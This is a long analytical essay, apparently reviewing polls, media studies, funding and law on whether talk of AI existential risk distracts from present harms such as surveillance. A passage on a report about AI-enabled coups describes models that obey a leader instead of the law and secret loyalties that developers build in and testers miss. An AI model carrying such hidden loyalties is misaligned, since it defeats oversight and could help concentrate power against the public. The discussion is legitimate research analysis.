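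Some experts explained their choices in their comments. One was most worried about biased systems, misinformation and scams because they "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Doubts about future AI seem to have been this expert's reason for putting present harms first. Another chose privacy and security because attackers who obtain personal data can use it to commit fraud or interfere with elections and infrastructure. This expert cared about privacy partly because losing it can lead to larger dangers, so the two worries were complements.

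### What the public notices

Polls suggest that many ordinary people also worry about both AI's effect on privacy and the risk of extinction. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports a national US poll in which 66% expected AI's effect on privacy by 2040 to be more negative than positive. Privacy was the public's greatest concern, ahead of employment at 55% and politics and elections at 51%. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If both figures held for the same population, at least 36% of people in it would hold both views, because the two percentages add up to 136%. This is only a rough minimum, since the polls questioned different people at different times.

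People readily tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few seem to think about its dangers much when nobody asks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet people in the five countries put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when considering the most important problems. More than two years of prominent warnings about extinction had not made AI a leading public worry, let alone made extinction people's only worry.

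Trippenbach and colleagues also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The public rarely searched Google for "AI extinction", even around the open letters of 2023 and the British summit that year. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI. If warnings of extinction get so little of the public's attention, they can't be taking much of it away from other things. This evidence dates from before September 2026, when senior employees' warnings got far more publicity.

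The researchers want to prevent an AI catastrophe, and say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act. But they advise campaigners to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, because public pressure over these could produce rules that also reduce the larger risks. Critics accuse the AI safety community of doing the reverse. The advice might not help opponents of surveillance, though, because a campaign that chooses its subjects by how well they mobilise people will drop facial recognition if messages about children do better.

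## Have news coverage, money and law moved away from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested individual readers, while Erich Grunewald looked in late 2023 for evidence about institutions, such as legislatures and foundations. He complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that both sides confidently asserted an answer and nobody seemed to have checked. Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. He examined new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

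### The evidence from 2023

Grunewald thought the policy record was evidence against the critics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, then the only major piece of Western AI policy since that spring's warnings, covered present harms. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and technology that protects privacy. This evidence is weaker now because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort.

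Grunewald also analysed Google searches. Searches about extinction might rise alongside searches about biased software only because a new chatbot had made people curious about AI, so he adjusted for general interest in AI. He then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 subjects, people and organisations. For ten of them, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. More interest in existential risk went with more interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with less interest in copyright and "AI ethics". All four effects were fairly small.

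Grunewald mentions copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but not "AI ethics", which is much closer to the critics' concerns. He accepts that his analysis is weak, because anything else that influenced both kinds of search would make it unreliable. None of his search terms concerned surveillance or privacy.

Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings. But people may have followed them to hear the case against the warnings, without being interested in present harms such as facial recognition.

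In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Timnit Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than Ford's 2021 grants to the same organisations. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect their priorities before the warnings about superintelligence.

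Grunewald doubted an argument popular on his own side, that environmentalists never call climate change a distraction from overfishing or the decline of birds. He thought that hardly any environmentalists cared only about the immediate problems, and that those few did complain that climate change took all the attention. He concluded that talk of existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far. But he was writing within nine months of the warnings, before most institutions could have changed course much.

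### What newspapers covered

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release, so even if privacy's share of that coverage had halved, the number of articles about it would have grown fivefold. It also found that the tone became more alarmed and that more articles mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them. Such vague alarm might make readers receptive to a campaign against police cameras, or it might leave them without a specific harm to campaign against.

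*We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes four stories that people tell about the technology. One warns of existential risk, one urges faster development, one concentrates on immediate harms, and one tries to deal with immediate and existential risks together. News about AI surged in 2023, and 46% of articles on generative AI were negative, according to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Hertie School, one co-author's university. But as Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) note in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Gilardi and colleagues measured the volume and sentiment of the news and only proposed the four stories. They didn't publish a count of articles for each story, so we can't tell whether the negative coverage was about present harms such as deepfakes or about extinction.

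*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an OpenAI model to sort the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic risks appeared in about 25% of the articles, privacy in 13.6%, discrimination in 13.0% and existential risk in 7.2%. Existential risk got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, where it appeared in 9% of articles. Right-wing outlets wrote about it somewhat more than left-wing ones.

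The model's classifications of harms often differed from the researchers', and about 15% of a hand-checked sample was in a plainly wrong category. However, the model detected at least 70% of the existential risks the researchers had identified. Even if none of its detections were false positives, the true figure would be only about 10%. Paywalls are a bigger problem, because the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and legislators and donors probably read more of the missing newspapers than most people do.

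In the same team's study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), privacy and security came second to last of seven categories, while a fifth of the American articles covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. But the safety category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as catastrophes. Within it, right-wing American outlets ran stories about human extinction, and left-wing ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. The team also used MIT's classification of risks, which groups mass surveillance with disinformation under malicious use. Malicious use was one of the two most common categories in every country, though the totals don't show how much of it was surveillance.

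Neither count follows the subjects over time, so neither can show a shift. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from the year before the boom in generative AI, when leading American newspapers wrote more about AI's current effects than about speculative futures. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) covers the Swedish press before and after ChatGPT. Articles about long-term risks became more common, but articles about short-term risks, such as police use of unreliable facial recognition, increased more. Most articles made no argument about risk. Sweden is a small country, and nobody knows what its newspapers would have printed without the warnings about superintelligence, but they clearly didn't stop covering present harms.

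News coverage may have shifted from surveillance to other present harms. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, used the AI Incident Database, a collection of press reports about things that have gone wrong with AI. Before 2023, facial recognition was among the systems most often reported. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to facial recognition, driverless cars and content moderation combined. Reports of malicious AI use, mostly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. These figures don't show whether the number of reports about facial recognition fell. If it did, the evidence suggests that deepfakes and fraud drew attention away from it, rather than talk of superintelligence.

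Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, gave Booth a plausible reason why surveillance makes poor news. He said privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident, but "they add up to quite significant harms overall". Editors would face this difficulty even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

Publicity for AI products also takes up space in the news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the Reuters Institute says its 2018 research linked nearly 60% of British articles about AI to industry products, initiatives or announcements. If newspapers had dropped their stories about extinction, they might have printed more stories about products instead of present harms.

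AI risk has since become a regular news subject. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks of every kind rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that AI appeared in about 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change appeared in about 2%. If AI coverage has displaced anything, it may well be coverage of a subject unrelated to AI. All these counts end before September 2026, when the warnings of extinction were probably most prominent.

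### Where the money went

Foundations have continued to increase their funding for work on present harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. That is an average of $100 million a year, compared with Jacob Haimes's estimate of about $180 million for AI safety in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the programme is only part of the spending on present harms. Civil liberties groups and trade unions, for example, pay for work on AI out of their general budgets.

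AI safety may well get more money than work on present harms from donors who give specifically to AI causes. But the two draw mostly on different donors, and those who cared about present harms promised more after 2023 than before. This supports Scott Alexander's view that the money for AI safety wouldn't otherwise have gone to research on biased algorithms. It is weaker evidence against David Thorstad's worry about donors and governments that want to fund "AI safety" but haven't decided what that includes.

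The funding programme Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, work, culture and security. Surveillance isn't among them, though a campaigner against police databases could apply under democracy or security. The programme's funders aren't superintelligence enthusiasts, so they had some other reason for choosing these priorities.

Shifts in public money are harder to trace. In 2023 the British government set aside an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Britain's Information Commissioner pays for privacy enforcement mainly with fees from organisations that handle personal data, so the taskforce's money did not come from that work. The institute could still have hired people the commissioner wanted. Measuring that would be a better test of distraction than comparing the two budgets, but nobody seems to have done it.

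### What researchers worked on

Kate Crawford complained in 2016 that superintelligence was drawing attention away from discrimination. Ten years later, discrimination was one of the best-studied risks in technical AI research. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. The number of papers on safety grew from about 600 a year to more than 2,000, or from 9% to 12% of all papers. False information and discrimination were the main subjects of the safety papers throughout.

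Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents that seven American and Chinese companies had published about their models. The companies wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the beginning. In the last two years they paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the critics would have predicted. But counting mentions of a harm doesn't show how much effort the companies put into addressing it.

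The neglected subjects were what AI does to its users' skills and mental health. Only ten of the 18,000 or so papers from 2025 dealt with such problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for this:

- Companies deal first with whatever the law requires.
- They have a commercial interest in products that people trust and feel comfortable using.
- Researchers can spot a violent image or a racist sentence more easily than a slow loss of skill.
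- Researchers prefer problems on which they expect quick progress.
- Academics tend to follow the industry, which has the money, the computers and many of the best people.

Superintelligence isn't among the reasons Chalkidis and Søgaard give for researchers' neglect of a present harm. They say the reasons rest heavily on their own perceptions, but the reasons are credible, and together they show how such neglect can happen without talk of superintelligence. Most also apply to surveillance, which harms people gradually, is often legal, and usually satisfies the customer who pays for it.

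Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count papers on surveillance or on losing control of AI. If they had, they would also have needed to read the surveillance papers closely, because a paper on recognising people in video might be meant to improve surveillance or to limit it.

### What the summits left out

Policymakers can overlook harms that are well documented. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, call this a "visibility gap". They reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the risks to individuals, societies and the natural world into 14 categories. Researchers had written about discrimination, privacy violations, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Yet the most prominent international efforts of 2023, the British AI Safety Summit and a G7 process, concentrated on technical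 safety and hypothetical catastrophes.

A summit's agenda determines which experts governments invite and which tests they later pay for. At the British summit, according to Grunewald, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that countries and existing international bodies could handle those problems better.

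Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have good evidence that the harms exist, but they analysed research papers and did not measure what officials would have discussed without the focus on existential risk. Later summits offer a partial test, because existential risk became less prominent at them. At the Paris summit of February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final declaration covered inclusion, work and the environment, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Much of the attention once given to extinction shifted to economic growth, and little went to surveillance.

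The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports a similar gap around the world. Safety and security form one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, while governments still don't adequately control surveillance, discrimination, misinformation or violence. This supports the critics' claim that present harms are neglected, but not their claim that talk of superintelligence is the cause. The index uses "safety" to mean qualities such as reliability and resistance to attack. A police force could improve safety in this sense by switching to a more reliable facial recognition system, without any concern about superintelligence.

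Governments haven't done especially well on advanced AI either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares how ready countries are to govern the most capable models. It found the most progress in setting up institutions. Technical safety, evaluation and checking whether companies comply were among the weaker areas.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is strong evidence against the view that warnings of extinction stop legislators from acting on surveillance. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, at the end of the year in which those warnings reached governments. It bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public, with exceptions that campaigners think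 are too wide.

The critics have a better case in the code of practice that followed. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. One chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which might pose a "systemic risk". The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination and privacy to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act gives both as examples of systemic risk.

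In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which does include risks to fundamental rights. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists most worried about extinction, chaired that report, so people who take existential risk seriously don't have to leave out rights.

The code's drafters partly gave way in the final version of July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that these include risks to fundamental rights. A company therefore has to examine loss of control every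 time, but has to examine privacy in the same way only if it decides that its model poses a systemic risk to it.

The AI safety community persuaded people to put loss of control on the compulsory list, but that doesn't explain why privacy isn't on it. CDT blames a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate or leak personal data, so on this reading such harms hardly count. The interpretation would seem natural to someone preoccupied with superintelligence, but also to a company that wanted fewer obligations.

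Companies had access to the drafting. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft, while Parliament hadn't been consulted on significant changes. An industry association complained that the code was still too prescriptive. The code is probably the best legal example of concern about advanced AI pushing present harms down a list, though lobbying may have contributed as much.

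In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and some policing, by up to 16 months in most cases. It said that technical standards weren't ready and that European companies needed simpler rules. Such a delay could hurt people subject to automated decisions far more than the order in which a voluntary code lists risks, and concern about superintelligence doesn't appear to have motivated it.

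### Britain drops bias

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The government created the institute in response to fears about advanced AI, then dropped a present harm when it had to set priorities. Critics could reasonably see this as the outcome they had predicted. But ministers sorted the risks by whether they threatened security, not by whether they lay in the future, and they kept two other present harms, fraud and the sexual abuse of children.

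Politics in Washington probably mattered more than Bostrom's arguments. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after joining the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The new US administration was then treating work on bias as a form of censorship. In March, Wired reported that the US standards agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions for scientists working with the American AI Safety Institute, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Fairness should have gained when safety lost if the two were competing for attention, but the administration removed both.

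### American laws

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which seemed to count against the critics. His decisions in autumn 2025 were closer to the reverse. He signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, and two weeks later vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required a person to review software's decisions to discipline or dismiss workers.

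SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Booth points out that this law and the EU's AI Act require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. This gives some support to the argument about visibility, because officials who relied on such reports would learn about a near-disaster but miss a gradual loss of privacy.

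Still, the two decisions don't show that the workplace bill failed because of SB 53. Business groups fought the workplace bill, and Newsom called it too broad. SB 53 affects a handful of rich companies and mostly requires disclosures that several of them already made, which is partly why Anthropic could support it. A rule on automated decisions affects every employer that uses the software, so it draws much more opposition. It would do so even if legislators cared equally about both dangers.

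California also acted on present harms that autumn. Newsom signed a law to protect users of companion chatbots and another that requires browsers to offer a setting for refusing the sale of personal data. The state's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions. New York, too, addressed both catastrophic risk and personal data in 2025. Shops had to begin telling customers in November when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on advanced models in December.

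In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems in hiring, housing and lending. After objections from technology companies and other employers, legislators voted in August 2025 to postpone its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. In the same order he criticised Colorado's law, arguing that it might force models to give false answers. Industry lobbying and party politics explain these events well enough without talk of superintelligence playing a part.

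The federal bill most relevant to surveillance failed because of national security objections, not because talk of superintelligence distracted legislators. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped intelligence agencies and the police from buying many kinds of personal records that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, even though legislators had been hearing about the risk of human extinction from AI for a year. The Biden administration opposed the bill because of its effect on intelligence and law enforcement, and the Senate never voted on it. Amodei later warned about the same kind of purchases in his dispute with the Defense Department.

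### The White House accord

The clearest example of talk of catastrophe influencing a government came in September 2026. That month, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, company heads signed voluntary standards at the White House called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

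These measures concern whether companies can control their own systems, not whether customers may use those systems for surveillance.

The accord probably would not have restricted surveillance even if Coxon had kept his job, because the same administration had punished Anthropic for keeping its ban on the mass surveillance of Americans. Without the warnings, the White House might not have asked the companies for anything.

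## How AI safety researchers have answered the critics

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who was spending a year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant much the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician whose own work leans towards safety, retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He had expected each community to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. People in AI safety almost never complained to him about ethicists' work, only about being told to keep quiet.

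Nobody seems to have counted the replies, so Häggström's account is one well-read participant's impression. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes colder treatment, in which some people in AI safety have dismissed the ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status, and some have gloated about the media attention their own ideas received. The paper withholds some of its references to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check how typical this was. But it is compatible with Häggström's account, because people can look down on a subject without asking anyone to stop discussing it.

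### Detailed replies and impatient ones

Few people in AI safety have answered a critic line by line. Matthew Gray did so for MIRI in 2017, replying to 22 of Cegłowski's arguments, and Scott Alexander did so in 2021, replying to Acemoglu. Gray spent only one paragraph on distraction, calling the fear of it "misplaced". He spent the rest of his reply on whether superintelligence is plausible and whether the people who believe in it are credible.

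Others have also treated distraction as a side issue. Häggström thinks it may matter more whether the existential risk is real. Erich Grunewald gathered the evidence from 2023 and concluded that the debate was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would stop arguing about distraction. But a campaigner against police cameras would still want to know how much attention talk of superintelligence takes from surveillance.

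Häggström mentions a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems. Gray had predicted this result, though Häggström doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been much less patient. He has complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had "derailed AGI notkilleveryoneism", his name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critical essay on the movement, he wanted a name that nobody could co-opt, because outsiders had taken over "AI safety" and then "AI alignment". The name didn't catch on. In a 2020 Twitter post that Häggström cites as an occasional snide remark, Yudkowsky wondered whether somebody in "AI ethics" was "Terribly Concerned" about something.

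In *Alignment and safety part one*, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. The director thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. A term that broad was bound to attract people who cared about those other problems, which makes it harder to blame outsiders for its wider use. David Thorstad has made the opposite complaint, that people worried about extinction captured a term that ought to cover more. People who make either complaint assume that whoever controls the name gets the attention and money that go with it.

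By complaining that small issues can derail work on preventing extinction, Yudkowsky also concedes more to the critics than he probably intended. His complaint implies that the two compete, so talk of extinction could presumably derail work on small issues too. Gray, writing for the institute that Yudkowsky founded, had predicted the opposite.

Soares explains the impatience more clearly in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. People had advised them to talk about job losses, terrorists who use chatbots, or the water that data centres need, and to keep quiet about extinction. Soares thinks listeners notice when someone argues for a cause he privately considers secondary. He also thinks the caution is unnecessary. At dinners in Washington, he recalls, guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official answered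 that he was more afraid of an AI that could improve itself and wipe everyone out within three years. Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

Soares accepts that the other harms are "real issues in their own right" and that the remedies overlap a little, but he objects that stopping deepfakes won't stop anyone from building a superintelligent machine. That is true, but a ban on superintelligence would likewise leave every working facial recognition camera in place. His advice also contradicts that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that messages about extinction moved the public least. They tested ordinary people, whereas Soares was describing politicians who had agreed to have dinner with him, so both could be right about their own audience.

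### Turning the charge around

In April 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as fairly definitive proof that existential risk doesn't distract people from immediate harms. He thought this should have been obvious, because explaining a new danger of something doesn't usually make its other dangers less frightening. He suggested that concerns about AI "ethics" were instead "poisoning the well" for existential risk, so badly that the Trump administration and many people in Congress couldn't stand the word "safety". He thought the same people would listen to the case about extinction once somebody had the chance to explain it.

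These claims can both be true because they describe different people. A voter who reads about biased hiring software may become more suspicious of AI in general, and so readier to believe that it could be catastrophic. An official who regards research on bias as left-wing politics may reject anything with the same label because he distrusts the people behind it, not because worrying about one harm leaves him less worry for another.

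The experiments don't answer the critics as completely as Mowshowitz suggests. If the bad reputation of concerns about bias can spread to concerns about extinction, the reverse can also happen, and a legislator who finds killer machines ridiculous might ignore the same organisation's warning about police databases. Mowshowitz allows for exceptions in politics, where opponents pick out the weakest of five concerns and pretend to have answered them all. That is a large exception, because government decisions about whether to restrict surveillance are political.

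*Alignment and safety part one* gives some support to the claim that the word "safety" has been discredited. It says the Trump administration and technology interests conflated "safety" with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The conflation was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. The writer isn't sure how well the tactic worked, but connects it with some organisations' switch to the term "AI security", which Britain's AI Safety Institute made in 2025.

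On this account, though, the damage was done by politicians and companies looking for a reason to dismiss the field, and they might have found another if nobody had studied bias. The damage also didn't last in the form Mowshowitz described. In September 2026, after people inside the laboratories had warned of extinction, the same administration invited company heads to the White House to sign safety standards.

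Mowshowitz sees a more serious conflict between different routes to catastrophe. Some people fear centralised power above all, and often describe it as a surveillance state. He thinks they tend to assume that someone will be able to make AI do what they want, although nobody knows how to do that. He also thinks that measures against either danger, centralised power or uncontrolled AI, can make the other worse. For example, giving many people access to the most powerful models would make it harder for one ruler to monopolise them, but also harder for anyone to switch off a dangerous model. If he is right, surveillance is one of the subjects on which worries about AI are least likely to reinforce each other, at least once people start choosing remedies.

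### Narayanan's concession

Arvind Narayanan responded to the same experiments by admitting, "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He no longer believed the version about individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, or the version about the coalitions that try to influence policy. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, "despite their general unwillingness to work together". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, not because of the experiments, and had already said so in talks and podcasts.

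Narayanan had little to gain from giving up the distraction argument. He and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, so he had not come to believe in superintelligence.

His concession is weaker as evidence about policy, because his only example was an order that President Trump had already revoked. He also didn't address Cegłowski's complaint about what occupies the people who run technology companies, or discuss which subjects young researchers choose. Few other critics seem to have withdrawn the charge, and those who wrote in September 2026 repeated it as if nobody had.

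### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Another reply is that people don't have to choose between addressing AI's present harms and preventing an existential catastrophe, because those harms could help cause one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) develop this idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, using a term from Toby Ord. An existential risk factor may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which might drive governments to build and use worse weapons than they would have dared to in peacetime.

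Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe by changing who has power over whom. If American officials fear that China is ahead in AI, they may neglect safety precautions, invest in autonomous weapons and refuse to cooperate on anything else. A technology company with more revenue than most countries' national income is hard for a government to regulate. A state that uses facial recognition, predictive policing and software that claims to read emotions gains knowledge of its citizens and power over them. Surveillance could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe without any superintelligent machine, under the definition they take from Toby Ord, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

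They offer this as a hypothesis. They don't estimate how much any of these effects adds to the risk, and they mostly leave out the ways AI might reduce it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the usual view that an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. She calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She includes surveillance among these disruptions because it reduces people's privacy and their trust in the institutions that govern them.

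Several harms from AI could together lead to a disaster, even if no single AI system caused it and none of the harms looked existential when it happened. For example, monitoring might lead people to distrust their government, and floods of fabricated video might lead them to distrust the news. If a pandemic then began, too few people might believe health officials' accurate advice, and an outbreak that the same country could once have contained might bring down its hospitals and then its economy.

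Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, in a 2023 television interview, set his own concerns apart from Gebru's, which he said were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is correct, Hinton was too quick to separate them. But the hypothesis depends on a threshold beyond which society can't recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves other researchers to work out where it lies. Until somebody locates it roughly, one can call almost any harm a step towards collapse. Yet surveillance can be terrible without bringing anyone closer to the end of civilisation. The East German secret police watched an enormous share of the population for decades, and the country's people recovered their freedom in 1989.

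Critics of the AI safety community have made much the same argument. In their paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, the weakened democracy fails to coordinate, and people are left unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe from a machine with the wrong goals, and suspect that it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They admit that showing this bias would require research.

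### Surveillance on the safety agenda

People who study existential risk were worrying about surveillance before Cegłowski's talk. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan contributed a chapter on totalitarianism to a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan worried that new technology might let a totalitarian regime survive what had ended earlier ones, such as the death of a leader or the example of freer countries abroad.

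In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published a report on coups carried out with AI. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and police to find opponents, and any of these people can refuse. A leader whose machines could do their work would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about systems that obey a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties that a developer builds into a model and testers fail to find, and a small group having sole use of the most capable systems. After the coup, the same machines could watch the whole population for signs of resistance, which once required many informers.

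The same year, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, philosophers prominent in longtermism, included AI-enabled autocracy in a list of "grand challenges". Loi and colleagues mention the list in a note, mainly to complain that it leaves out the environment. So it is no longer accurate, if it ever was, to say that people who think about superintelligence ignore surveillance. Dario Amodei's quarrel with the Defense Department shows that concern about surveillance can also affect what a company does.

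Whether this answers the critics depends on which kind of surveillance they mean. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. Campaigners against facial recognition consider his arrest a serious wrong in itself. It would hold little interest for someone studying coups, because the software was poor, the police were local and nobody was trying to overthrow the government. If surveillance matters only as a step towards permanent tyranny, a case like this hardly matters, and a researcher with a limited budget would do better to look for hidden loyalties in advanced models.

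The remedies differ in the same way. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to check models for secret loyalties and to keep any one person from controlling the best systems. These measures could prevent a coup, but they wouldn't have kept Williams out of jail. A rule against arresting people on the basis of a computer match might have, though it would barely affect the chance of a coup. Some measures would serve both purposes, such as a law against buying location data without a warrant, since a future tyrant could also use those records.

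The research on coups therefore answers the charge that AI safety neglects surveillance better than the charge that it neglects the people surveillance is harming now. Loi and colleagues would object to weighing those people's rights against future benefits, because they hold that no future benefit, however large, can outweigh a person's rights. Many people in AI safety would agree that what happened to Williams was wrong, but their theories of existential risk don't explain why it was wrong.

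### Whether there are two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the division into two camps is a stereotype, and that repeating it makes it truer. The usual labels are misleading. "Near-term" harms such as discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, while "long-term" loss of control might arrive within a decade. The labels "ethics" and "safety" overlap, because longtermism is a position in ethics and a biased police system is a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. There are also far more than two groups, including security professionals, supporters of open-source software and people who want AI to develop faster. A person can agree with one camp about the concentration of power and with the other about how capable AI will become. Evan Greer fits neither stereotype, campaigning against surveillance while taking the danger from advanced AI seriously.

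They trace many of the disagreements to a single one, about how likely it is that someone will build an AI nobody can control. People who think this is likely will naturally consider it urgent, want money spent on preventing it and favour drastic rules. People who think it is close to impossible will wonder why anyone raises it, and may start to doubt the good faith of those who do.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions in 82% of the opposing pairs, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. The guests who clashed over existential risk disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about what is valuable.

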